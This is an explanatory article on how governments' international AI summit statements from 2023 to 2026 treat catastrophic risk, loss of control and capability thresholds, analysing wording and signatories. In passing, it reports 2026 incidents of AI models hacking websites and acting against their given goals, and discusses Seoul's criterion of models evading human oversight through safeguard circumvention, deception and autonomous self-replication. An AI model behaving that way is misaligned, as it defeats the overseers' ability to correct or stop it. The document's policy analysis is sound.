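# Government positions on catastrophic and existential AI risk in international summit statements

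## What a summit statement is and what a government does by signing one

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international meetings on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and almost every one has ended with a joint text on the technology's benefits and risks. The first meeting was at Bletchley Park in England, and later ones were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In the autumn of 2026 there were also two open calls for leaders to join and a special summit in Barbados, co-hosted by the United Nations. Some of the texts mention catastrophe or people losing control of AI systems, while others barely mention danger. Together with leaders' speeches at the same events, these texts are the best evidence of what governments are willing to say in public about the most serious risks of AI.

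A summit statement is a text that comes out of an international meeting. Governments endorse it by agreeing to be listed as supporters. None of these statements is legally binding, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. Governments have nonetheless argued over the wording and sometimes refused to sign.

### How the text comes about

The host usually writes the first draft. Officials from the invited governments then exchange amendments, and by diplomatic custom they keep disputed words in square brackets until one side concedes. Leaders tend to arrive when the text is nearly finished. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced agreement on the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of a two-day meeting, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand.

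Negotiations over who will sign a statement can continue after its wording is settled. On the last day of the Paris summit in February 2025, a spokesman for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that talks were continuing and that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's *VS en GB weigeren verklaring AI-top Parijs te ondertekenen* (2025). Britain did not sign. A year later in New Delhi, the Indian government delayed releasing the summit's declaration by a day to collect more signatures, Free Malaysia Today reported.

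A government that dislikes a passage can press for a change, decline to sign, or sign and explain how it understands the text. Treaty law provides for the last option through reservations, in which a state joining a treaty declares that it excludes or modifies the legal effect of a provision for itself. A summit statement has no legal effect to exclude, so a government uses a footnote or a public remark instead. On 20 February 2026 the head of the US delegation in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The next day the United States appeared among the signatories. His remark served roughly the same purpose as a reservation, since it gave other governments notice that Washington did not regard its signature as consent to global rules.

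More often, negotiators write exceptions into the text itself, where they apply to every signer. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signers promise to collaborate on policy "as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". A closing note extends the word "countries" to international organisations acting within their own powers, which allowed the European Union to take part without claiming powers that belong to its members. The published declaration contains no reservation by any named country, and governments had little need for one because these clauses are so loose.

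### Treaties, resolutions, declarations, calls and speeches

A treaty is an agreement under international law. A government normally signs it and later ratifies it, in many countries with parliament's consent, and the state is then bound by its terms. Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 affirmed the importance of acting consistently with one such treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in a text that the Australian Government reprinted with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their affirmation did not change the law, because the convention already prohibited its parties from making chemical weapons. Ratifying a treaty is the strongest written evidence of a government's position, because the state accepts that others may hold it to the terms.

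The United Nations Security Council can pass resolutions that bind all member states, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which forbids them to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. Its resolutions still show where governments stand when a member asks for a recorded vote, because every government present must then vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the record is public. The Assembly can also adopt a resolution by consensus, without a vote, as it did with its first resolution on AI in March 2024. Consensus shows only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, which is well short of active support.

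A negotiated declaration, such as the one from Bletchley, resembles a consensus resolution in that every signer has accepted every sentence, at least enough not to refuse to sign over it. The finished text doesn't show which sentences a particular government wanted and which it merely tolerated. It is therefore fair to quote a line from the Bletchley Declaration as something that India and Brazil were both willing to sign in November 2023, but not as the considered view of either.

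In an open call, a few governments settle the text first and then invite others to sign. Finland and Norway did this on 21 September 2026 with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published with a note that it remained open to leaders of other countries. The call is good evidence of what its sponsors think. A government that joins later accepts the text as written. A missing signature is much weaker evidence of a government's position, since that government may disagree, still be consulting its ministries, or prefer a rival initiative.

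A host can also publish a text of its own. After Bletchley, the UK government issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its capacity as chair, separately from the declaration that the countries had agreed. The Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November 2026 produced only a text of this kind, an appeal from its two hosts, the UN and Barbados. The journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, who discussed the plans beforehand with the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the aim as finding practical ways to cooperate without negotiating formal rules. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* (2026) pointed out that the appeal was not an agreement. A government's attendance at a summit is not evidence that it supports such an appeal.

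A speech commits the speaker's government to even less on paper than a summit statement does, but it can show a position far more clearly than a joint text because nobody else has edited it. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, on the same day that Canada and others were promoting the Finnish and Norwegian call. Counting speeches is a cruder way to study positions. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI at the Assembly in 2026, up from close to 50 the year before and three in 2017. These figures show that attention has grown, but a country that mentions AI may be worried about it, hopeful about it, or asking for money to buy computers.

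Critics often dismiss summit statements because they lack legal force. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents of the call that France launched in November 2026, but he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026) that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, criticised the New Delhi declaration more strongly. She took its broad support, and especially the US signature, as a sign that it suited the industry and did not protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought the same declaration "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build binding law on it.

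Kak's inference does not always hold, although each additional government can ask for softer wording. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a text that describes the dangers in much more detail. Signing also has political consequences, because other states and critics at home can quote the text back at a government that has signed it. If signing had no consequences, the United States and Britain would have had no reason to refuse in Paris.

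Those consequences do not always outlast a change of government. Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and the United States signed it under Joe Biden, but different governments made the decisions of February 2025. A new government that wants to leave a treaty has to follow a procedure, and other states will notice, whereas it can abandon a summit statement by no longer mentioning it. This is one reason to attach a date to any claim that a country "supports" a statement.

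### Frontier AI, its dangers and their size

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing computer code to answering questions about chemistry. At Bletchley, governments applied the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because the standard rises as models improve, the term refers to much more powerful systems in a 2026 text than it did in 2023.

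Misuse and loss of control are two ways that AI could cause harm. Misuse is when people deliberately cause harm with an AI system, for instance when a terrorist group uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Systems can behave in ways people don't want without reaching that point. Gill told Goldberg about incidents in 2026 in which AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. As long as the developer can still shut such a system down, the incident is a failure of control and a warning, but not a full loss of control.

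Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in 2002.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a catastrophe but not an existential one. It killed tens of millions of people, yet within a generation the world's population was larger than before. A pandemic would be existential if it killed everyone or left so few survivors that they could never rebuild. Besides the deaths it caused, it would remove every later generation and leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Existential disasters are a type of catastrophe, and very few catastrophes come close to being one.

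The cause of an AI harm doesn't determine its size. Misuse could kill a few people or, in principle, everyone, and a system that escapes its operators' control might only cost money. So a government that signs a sentence about catastrophic misuse has taken no position on whether AI could end humanity or escape human control. Journalists and campaigners often conflate these claims, which causes much of the confusion about what governments "admitted" at a summit.

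### Five questions to put to a clause

To find out what a government has accepted, a reader can put the same five questions to any sentence in these texts:

1. Which harm does the sentence name, and how large is it?
2. What causes the harm?
3. How strong is the verb?
4. Who must act?
5. Who signed?

Diplomats choose verbs from a scale of strength that they all know, though no law defines it. To "note" something is to register it without taking a view. To "recognise" or "acknowledge" it is to accept that it is true, and to "affirm" it is to do so with more emphasis. A government that uses these verbs does not promise to act. "Encourage" and "call for" concern action, but usually by others. For its own actions, a government may say that it "aims", "intends" or "plans" to do something, which leaves room for failure. "Resolve" and "commit" are about as strong as a non-binding text gets, while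 treaties generally use "shall". Phrases such as "where appropriate" weaken any of these verbs.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement shows how much the choice of verb can matter. The ministers say they are "committed" four times: to a good environment for innovation, to wider access to AI resources, to AI education and to advances in the technology. The chapter on safety never uses the word "committed"; there the ministers recognise, acknowledge, affirm, aim and plan.

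A short clause in the Bletchley Declaration illustrates these questions. In it, governments "note the potential for unforeseen risks" from "the capability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content". The harm is "unforeseen risks" of unstated size, so the clause is not a claim about catastrophe. The cause is AI's ability to produce or alter text, sound and pictures that deceive. The clause leaves open whether a person intends the deception, though misuse is the natural reading. The verb, "note", is the weakest on the scale. The clause requires no action, which explains why 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union could accept it.

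The next sentence uses a stronger verb and at least concerns action. In it, the governments "affirm the necessity and urgency" of addressing this and the other issues the paragraph lists, but they don't specify who must act or by when. Had they written "we commit to require developers to label AI-generated video by 2025", the cause would have been much the same, but every other answer would have changed, quite possibly including the list of signers.

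### The meetings from November 2023 to November 2026

Counts of who signed a statement often differ, even when they are based on the same list. The Finnish and Norwegian call carried 22 names on its first day. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 leaders, while Karadeglija reported 20 countries. Both were right, because Finland's president and prime minister each signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Her signature did not count as one from each EU member state, and France, for example, was not on the list that day. By about 21 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to figures from Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* (2026).

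Counting attendees as signatories is another source of error. The Paris Statement of February 2025, which Canada's Prime Minister's Office released as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens by referring to participants from over 100 countries. But the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* (2025), counted 61 signatories.

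The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a different document, and the Dutch government publishes it as the "Paris Declaration". The leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists none of their countries among the six first signatories. Global News also counted Japan among the initial supporters. Two weeks later, in a video message to Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

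The table's four country columns show each country's position at the first count. "Not stated" means that the report of that count does not show whether the country signed.

| Meeting and host | Text | Endorsers and date of count | United States | China | United Kingdom | India | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023; United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, 1 November 2023; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | UK government |
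| Seoul, 21 May 2024; Republic of Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Australian Government |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024; Republic of Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Australian Government |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025; France | Paris Statement | 61 countries, 11 February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Aktuálně.cz |
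| New Delhi, February 2026; India | AI Impact Summit declaration | 86 countries, 21 February 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Free Malaysia Today |
| Open call, 21 September 2026; Finland and Norway | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September 2026; 32 states and the Commission, about 21 November 2026 | No | No | No | No | President of the Republic of Finland; Head Topics |
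| Paris, 9 November 2026; France | Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies, 9 November 2026; 17 states and 10 developers, about 21 November 2026; 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, 23 November 2026 | No | No | No | No | BetaKit; Head Topics; dpa-AFX |
| Bridgetown, 23 November 2026; United Nations and Barbados | Call from Bridgetown | Hosts' appeal, with no list of endorsers on 23 November 2026 | No list | No list | No list | No list | Berliner Zeitung |

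## Catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 is a little over a thousand words long and contains the word "catastrophic" once, in a paragraph on frontier AI. The declaration also covers scientific research, help for developing countries and the everyday uses of AI.

### The host's aims and the signers

Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. A few days earlier the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes Sunak as saying he wanted to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

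The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, set out five objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action, international cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research, and a demonstration of AI's benefits. Officials focused the discussion on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, which were already working on them.

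Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. The countries include the United States, Japan and the larger Western European states, as well as India, Indonesia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not Russia.

China signed the declaration, although *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says its participation had been "highly uncertain" beforehand. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He told the opening session that AI should remain under human control and that developing countries needed a larger voice in governing it, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that attended. Two weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that also called for human control of AI and for stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing it. China had thus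 already accepted both dangers on the British agenda, misuse and loss of control, in a document of its own, which must have made the declaration easier to sign.

### What counts as frontier AI

The declaration's definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", including foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that people can adapt them to many uses. It also covers "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning systems built for one or a few tasks, if they could cause harm.

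The words "match or exceed" brought the best models of the day, such as GPT-4, within the declaration's definition of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft launched in July 2023, applied the term only to models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which would exclude every model already on the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. By adding "match", the governments addressed his objection about existing models, but not his objection that the term was a moving target.

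The declaration's definition of frontier AI contains no date, measure of computing power or test, so a developer can't work out from it whether a particular model qualifies. It refers to the capabilities of "today's most advanced models" without saying what "today" means. If it means the day of signing, a great many models released since then qualify. If it moves forward with the technology, GPT-4 stopped qualifying long ago. The second reading suits the word "frontier" better, but the governments did not choose between them.

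The reference to narrow AI matters most for biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) had excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The declaration can cover such systems, although it is unclear how a system with a single skill could "match" a general-purpose model. The drafters presumably meant a comparable ability to cause harm. Later definitions are broader still. The one in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, as well as groups of agents and physical systems such as robots.

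### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The central sentence of the Bletchley Declaration is about "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments write that such harm is possible, whether "deliberate or unintentional", and they trace it to "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments state as fact, in their own name, that "there is potential" for catastrophic harm. Elsewhere in the text they note, recognise or affirm things, but this statement has no such diplomatic verb, which makes it as firm as such a text gets. It asserts only a possibility, however, so a government could sign it whether it puts the odds of disaster at one in ten or one in a million. The sentence also gives no date and doesn't specify whether the danger lay in the models of 2023 or only in later ones.

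The declaration's phrase "serious, even catastrophic" ranks catastrophic harm above serious harm, but the governments defined neither word. Some companies have since defined "catastrophic" more exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which reserves the word for outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". A cyberattack that wiped out a country's bank records might not meet that definition if the banks could restore them from back-ups. Under the declaration, governments could disagree about whether the same attack was catastrophic or merely serious, and they could not resolve the disagreement from the text.

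The declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm doesn't specify who would be harmed. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) says the signers acknowledged "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", but the words "to humanity" are not in the sentence. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about extinction from AI, read it more carefully and observed in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* that the text did not go as far as mentioning an AI takeover or the death of everyone.

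The signers did not rule out extinction either. British and American leaders spoke more freely about it in their own speeches that autumn, and it came up in the summit's discussions. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a session on loss of control. According to her summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' notes from the first day, current models pose no existential risk, but there is too little evidence to rule one out for future models. These notes, like Britain's general summary of the summit, are chairs' texts and not part of what the signers agreed.

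The phrase "deliberate or unintentional" covers two kinds of cause. Deliberate harm is misuse, while unintentional harm includes ordinary accidents as well as loss of control. For example, engineers who black out a power grid by following a model's faulty advice have caused an accident, but they can still switch the model off.

The final phrase, about "the most significant capabilities", limits the claim to what the strongest models can do. The sentence would not cover a biased credit-scoring program, which could damage many lives without any frontier capability.

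### Control, intent and the named domains

Three sentences earlier, the governments write that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to.

The declaration's phrase "issues of control" is softer than "loss of control", which British officials had used in their introduction to the summit they hosted. An issue of control could be a system that nobody can shut down or just a chatbot that ignores an instruction. The officials had also wanted AI to fit "our values and intentions", but the declaration mentions only intent. Governments as different as those of China and the United States may have found it easier to leave values out.

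Alignment with human intent does not protect against misuse, because a model that faithfully helps a terrorist is doing what a human intends. The Declaration also gives no guidance on whose intent counts when a developer, a user and a government want different things.

A week after the summit, a British minister used the stronger term, loss of control. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he reported that attendees had found harm from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". This is the host government's account of a discussion. Anyone arguing that India or Brazil accepted the possibility of losing control of AI can quote only the declaration's weaker phrase. For China, they can also quote Wu's speech.

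The governments say these dangers arise partly because the capabilities in question "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a session on this problem. His summary in the UK government's collection adds that models can connect to other systems, which makes it even harder to predict before release what they will do.

In the declaration, the governments say they are "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they describe disinformation as an existing risk that frontier AI "may amplify". The declaration uses the words "such as" to present these as examples, so it does not exclude others, such as chemical weapons. The UK government's press release put cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in a single list.

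The evidence presented that day was more modest than the word "catastrophic" might suggest. Participants in the session on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models like GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models became more capable and more widely available.

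### What the signers undertook to do

The governments use the verb "resolve" four times: to work together on safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research, and to keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. They come closest to promising action against a danger when they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to judge when action is appropriate.

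The word "commit" does not appear in the agreed text, although the minister told the UK Parliament that the declaration had "committed countries" to further scientific collaboration. The signatories' agenda includes "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country makes its own. No government promised to test a model, license a developer or stop a dangerous project.

The declaration describes companies' duty in strong terms but asks little of them, and no company signed it. Governments "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. *Securing the Future of GenAI* calls this "primary responsibility", which goes too far, because the declaration does not rank developers above governments in responsibility. The signers also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce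 dangerous capabilities, but only as "context-appropriate", so a company can decide how much to reveal.

The next day, ten countries and the EU went further at a meeting with leading AI companies, where they agreed on the need to assess new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments also planned to build their own testing capacity and share results. The main verbs were still "recognise" and "plan". Fewer than half of those that had endorsed the declaration supported this more specific plan, and China, India and Brazil were not among the governments named. However, all the countries present welcomed a joint scientific report on frontier AI.

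### Testing the wording on two cases

If a small group with modest training in biology used a frontier model to make a virus more contagious, released it and killed several million people, the harm would fit the Declaration's description. It would be deliberate, involve biotechnology, which is one of the named domains, and be catastrophic by any reasonable reading. If the virus had instead escaped from a laboratory using the same model for legitimate work, the Declaration would still cover the harm, as "unintentional".

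Only the causal link could be in doubt. The harm has to stem from the model's most significant capabilities, so the sentence hardly applies if the group got nothing from the model beyond what an ordinary textbook contains. The developer's framework mentioned above addresses this by considering how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, but the governments set no such test.

A slow transfer of decisions to machines is much harder to fit under "catastrophic harm". Over twenty years, banks, courts and ministries might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheap and usually right. The staff who could do the work would retire, and nobody would replace them. Eventually officials would still sign the decisions but could no longer check or reverse them.

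The word "unintentional" applies only loosely, because people chose every step of this process and only the overall result was unintended. The phrase about "alignment with human intent" may not apply at all, since each system may have done exactly what its operators asked. Governments could also disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. If the courts function and people are prosperous, one government could argue that nothing bad has happened, and another that a people unable to govern itself has lost almost everything. The declaration contains no criterion for deciding between these views.

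The case clearly falls under "catastrophic harm" only if the transfer causes large, recognisable damage, for example if the systems fail together and nobody knows how to take over. The damage could also be indirect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks. A society whose institutions have been weakened by these harms might handle a war or a pandemic badly, but the resulting harm would stem from weak institutions at least as much as from a model's capabilities.

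The governments list "appropriate human oversight" among the matters that need attention, but in a passage on AI in general, far from the warning of catastrophe. Teo's summary comes closer to the case with a sentence that does not appear in the declaration: "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system".

### The dispute over present and extreme harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the meeting was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The signatories wanted attention for people whom algorithms had fired or unfairly profiled for loans, and for people living under biometric surveillance.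 Civil society groups at the summit also asked governments to regulate well-established harms first, according to *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (Axios, 2023).

The journal Nature had already argued along these lines in a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to race to build one, which brought technology firms investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

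In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this principle, even the mere "potential" for catastrophic harm that the declaration mentions could justify considerable attention. Price also thought that good regulation would have to deal with both present harms and possible catastrophes. However, his principle doesn't show how to divide the time at a two-day meeting, which was the subject of the open letter.

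Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extreme danger distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

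This is fairly good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one thing at a time, but it is weak evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time and money and must decide what to put on an agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on institutions and funding as an open question.

The declaration partly answers the critics. Before discussing frontier AI, the governments note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses "significant risks" there. They list human rights, fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues that need attention. They call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them, as well as deceptive content. On frontier risks, they affirm only that it is "especially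 urgent" to deepen their understanding of the dangers and possible remedies. The wording alone suggests that they were more ready to act on bias than on catastrophic risk.

However, the research network and agenda that the signers committed to are for frontier safety, and the signers expect future AI safety summits to deal with frontier risks. On bias and privacy, they mostly "welcome" work that others are doing. Only one of the four sessions on risks at Bletchley Park dealt mainly with harm to society. The critics were therefore right about the summit's priorities, but the signers did not ignore present harms.

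The declaration does not address one of their complaints, the concentration of economic power, although it does discuss bias, privacy and fairness. The open letter objected to the growing power of a few big technology companies. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned the assembled leaders about "the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions.

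## Severe risks and capability thresholds in the Seoul statements

The governments at Bletchley accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not say how to recognise a model capable of it. In Seoul six months later, ministers described two abilities that could make a model's risks "severe". They also planned to work out capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards or consultation between states.

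### Three texts and two lists of signers

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

The leaders' declaration mainly sets out general aims, and only the ministers' statement discusses severe risks in detail. The declaration calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and refers to a "broad range of risks", but neither it nor its annex uses the words "catastrophic" or "severe". The annex lists steps that governments may take together, such as sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, and states an ambition to build an international research network.

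In the texts that the Australian Government reprinted, China is not listed as a signatory to the leaders' declaration or the Ministerial Statement. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, reports that the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, so its absence from the declaration means little. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more significant, because Chinese officials attended in person and joined that day's talks on safety, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). The Independent reported explicitly that China did not sign, but the press release gives no reason.

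Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time in Seoul. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia signed both times, so the more detailed Seoul text had support beyond rich Western countries.

### What would make a risk severe

The ministers described the capabilities a model would need to pose a severe risk. They did not use the word "catastrophic" or specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a harm severe.

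The ministers' weapons criterion covers a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, with the "development, production, acquisition or use" of chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Helping a group to buy a nerve agent would therefore count even if the model could not explain how to make one. The word "meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats encyclopedia entries, but the ministers gave no way to measure it. The criterion does not cover a government's own weapons programme. It also omits nuclear weapons, although the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with Resolution 1540, which does cover nuclear weapons.

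The oversight criterion covers a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers gave three examples of how this might happen:

- "safeguard circumvention";
- "manipulation and deception";
- "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval or permission, as when a system copies itself to other computers and changes itself to keep running there.

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its testers but rarely do so. The ministers said that any risk assessment might consider propensities, yet they mentioned them in the oversight criterion but not the weapons criterion. This makes sense because in the weapons case the intention comes from a human.

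The ministers' phrase "evade human oversight" is much more specific than the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control". It is weaker than "loss of control", a term they avoided, because a system can evade oversight briefly before an engineer notices and switches it off.

The ministers wanted assessors to consider these abilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Suppose a model can design a toxin, but its developer has blocked every question about toxins. The model still has the dangerous capability, even if the risk to the public is small while the block works. The ministers therefore suggested that an assessment might also consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how people could foreseeably misuse the model, and how widely they use it.

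The ministers' examples of severe risks in Seoul don't include cyberattacks. At Bletchley, governments had been "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology; in Seoul, they kept biology and added chemistry. They did not claim that their list was complete, so the omission doesn't show that they thought hacking was harmless. But a government can't cite the Seoul text to support treating a model's hacking ability as a severe risk in its own right.

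### How a capability threshold works

Setting a threshold takes four decisions. The following example, with invented figures, concerns biological weapons:

1. **Choose a capability.** "Help with biological weapons" is too broad to observe. "Help people without laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus" is narrower.
2. **Choose a test.** Testers give 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. The testers switch off the model's refusals, because they want to measure the risk without mitigations.
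3. **Set a level.** The model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the share of volunteers who succeed.
4. **Fix what follows.** The developer has to withhold the model until independent experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards, and has to inform the governments that agreed the threshold.

If 5 out of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 10 out of 100 succeed with the model, the success rate has doubled, and the model has crossed a threshold set at doubling. A government that set its threshold at a rise of 20 percentage points would conclude from the same results that the model was well below it. The difference between 5 and 10 successes could also easily be due to chance.

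The ministers completed only part of the first step, by naming two abilities in broad terms. They planned to share good practice and data on testing "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines. They did not set a capability level or specify what would happen if a model reached it. The closest they came to specifying a consequence was recognising a need for "proactive measures" on capabilities that could result in severe risks.

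### The promise for the Paris summit

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This is a cautious promise, because officials could have kept it by circulating a discussion paper that no minister adopted.

The British government described it in firmer terms. According to its press release, countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, as 16 had pledged the day before, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

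Governments did not deliver what Donelan described. The Paris Statement of February 2025 contains no capability threshold, and governments had published no shared set of thresholds by then. Officials may have exchanged drafts, which would satisfy the promise's literal wording. The ministers had also looked forward to a final scientific report on the safety of advanced AI before the Paris summit, and it appeared in January 2025.

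Governments still had no shared thresholds in the autumn of 2026. In September, the President of Finland published a call asking UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but as Hindustan Times noted, it does not specify the thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These standards would be for discussion, about two and a half years after Seoul.

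### The criteria applied to the Hugging Face incident

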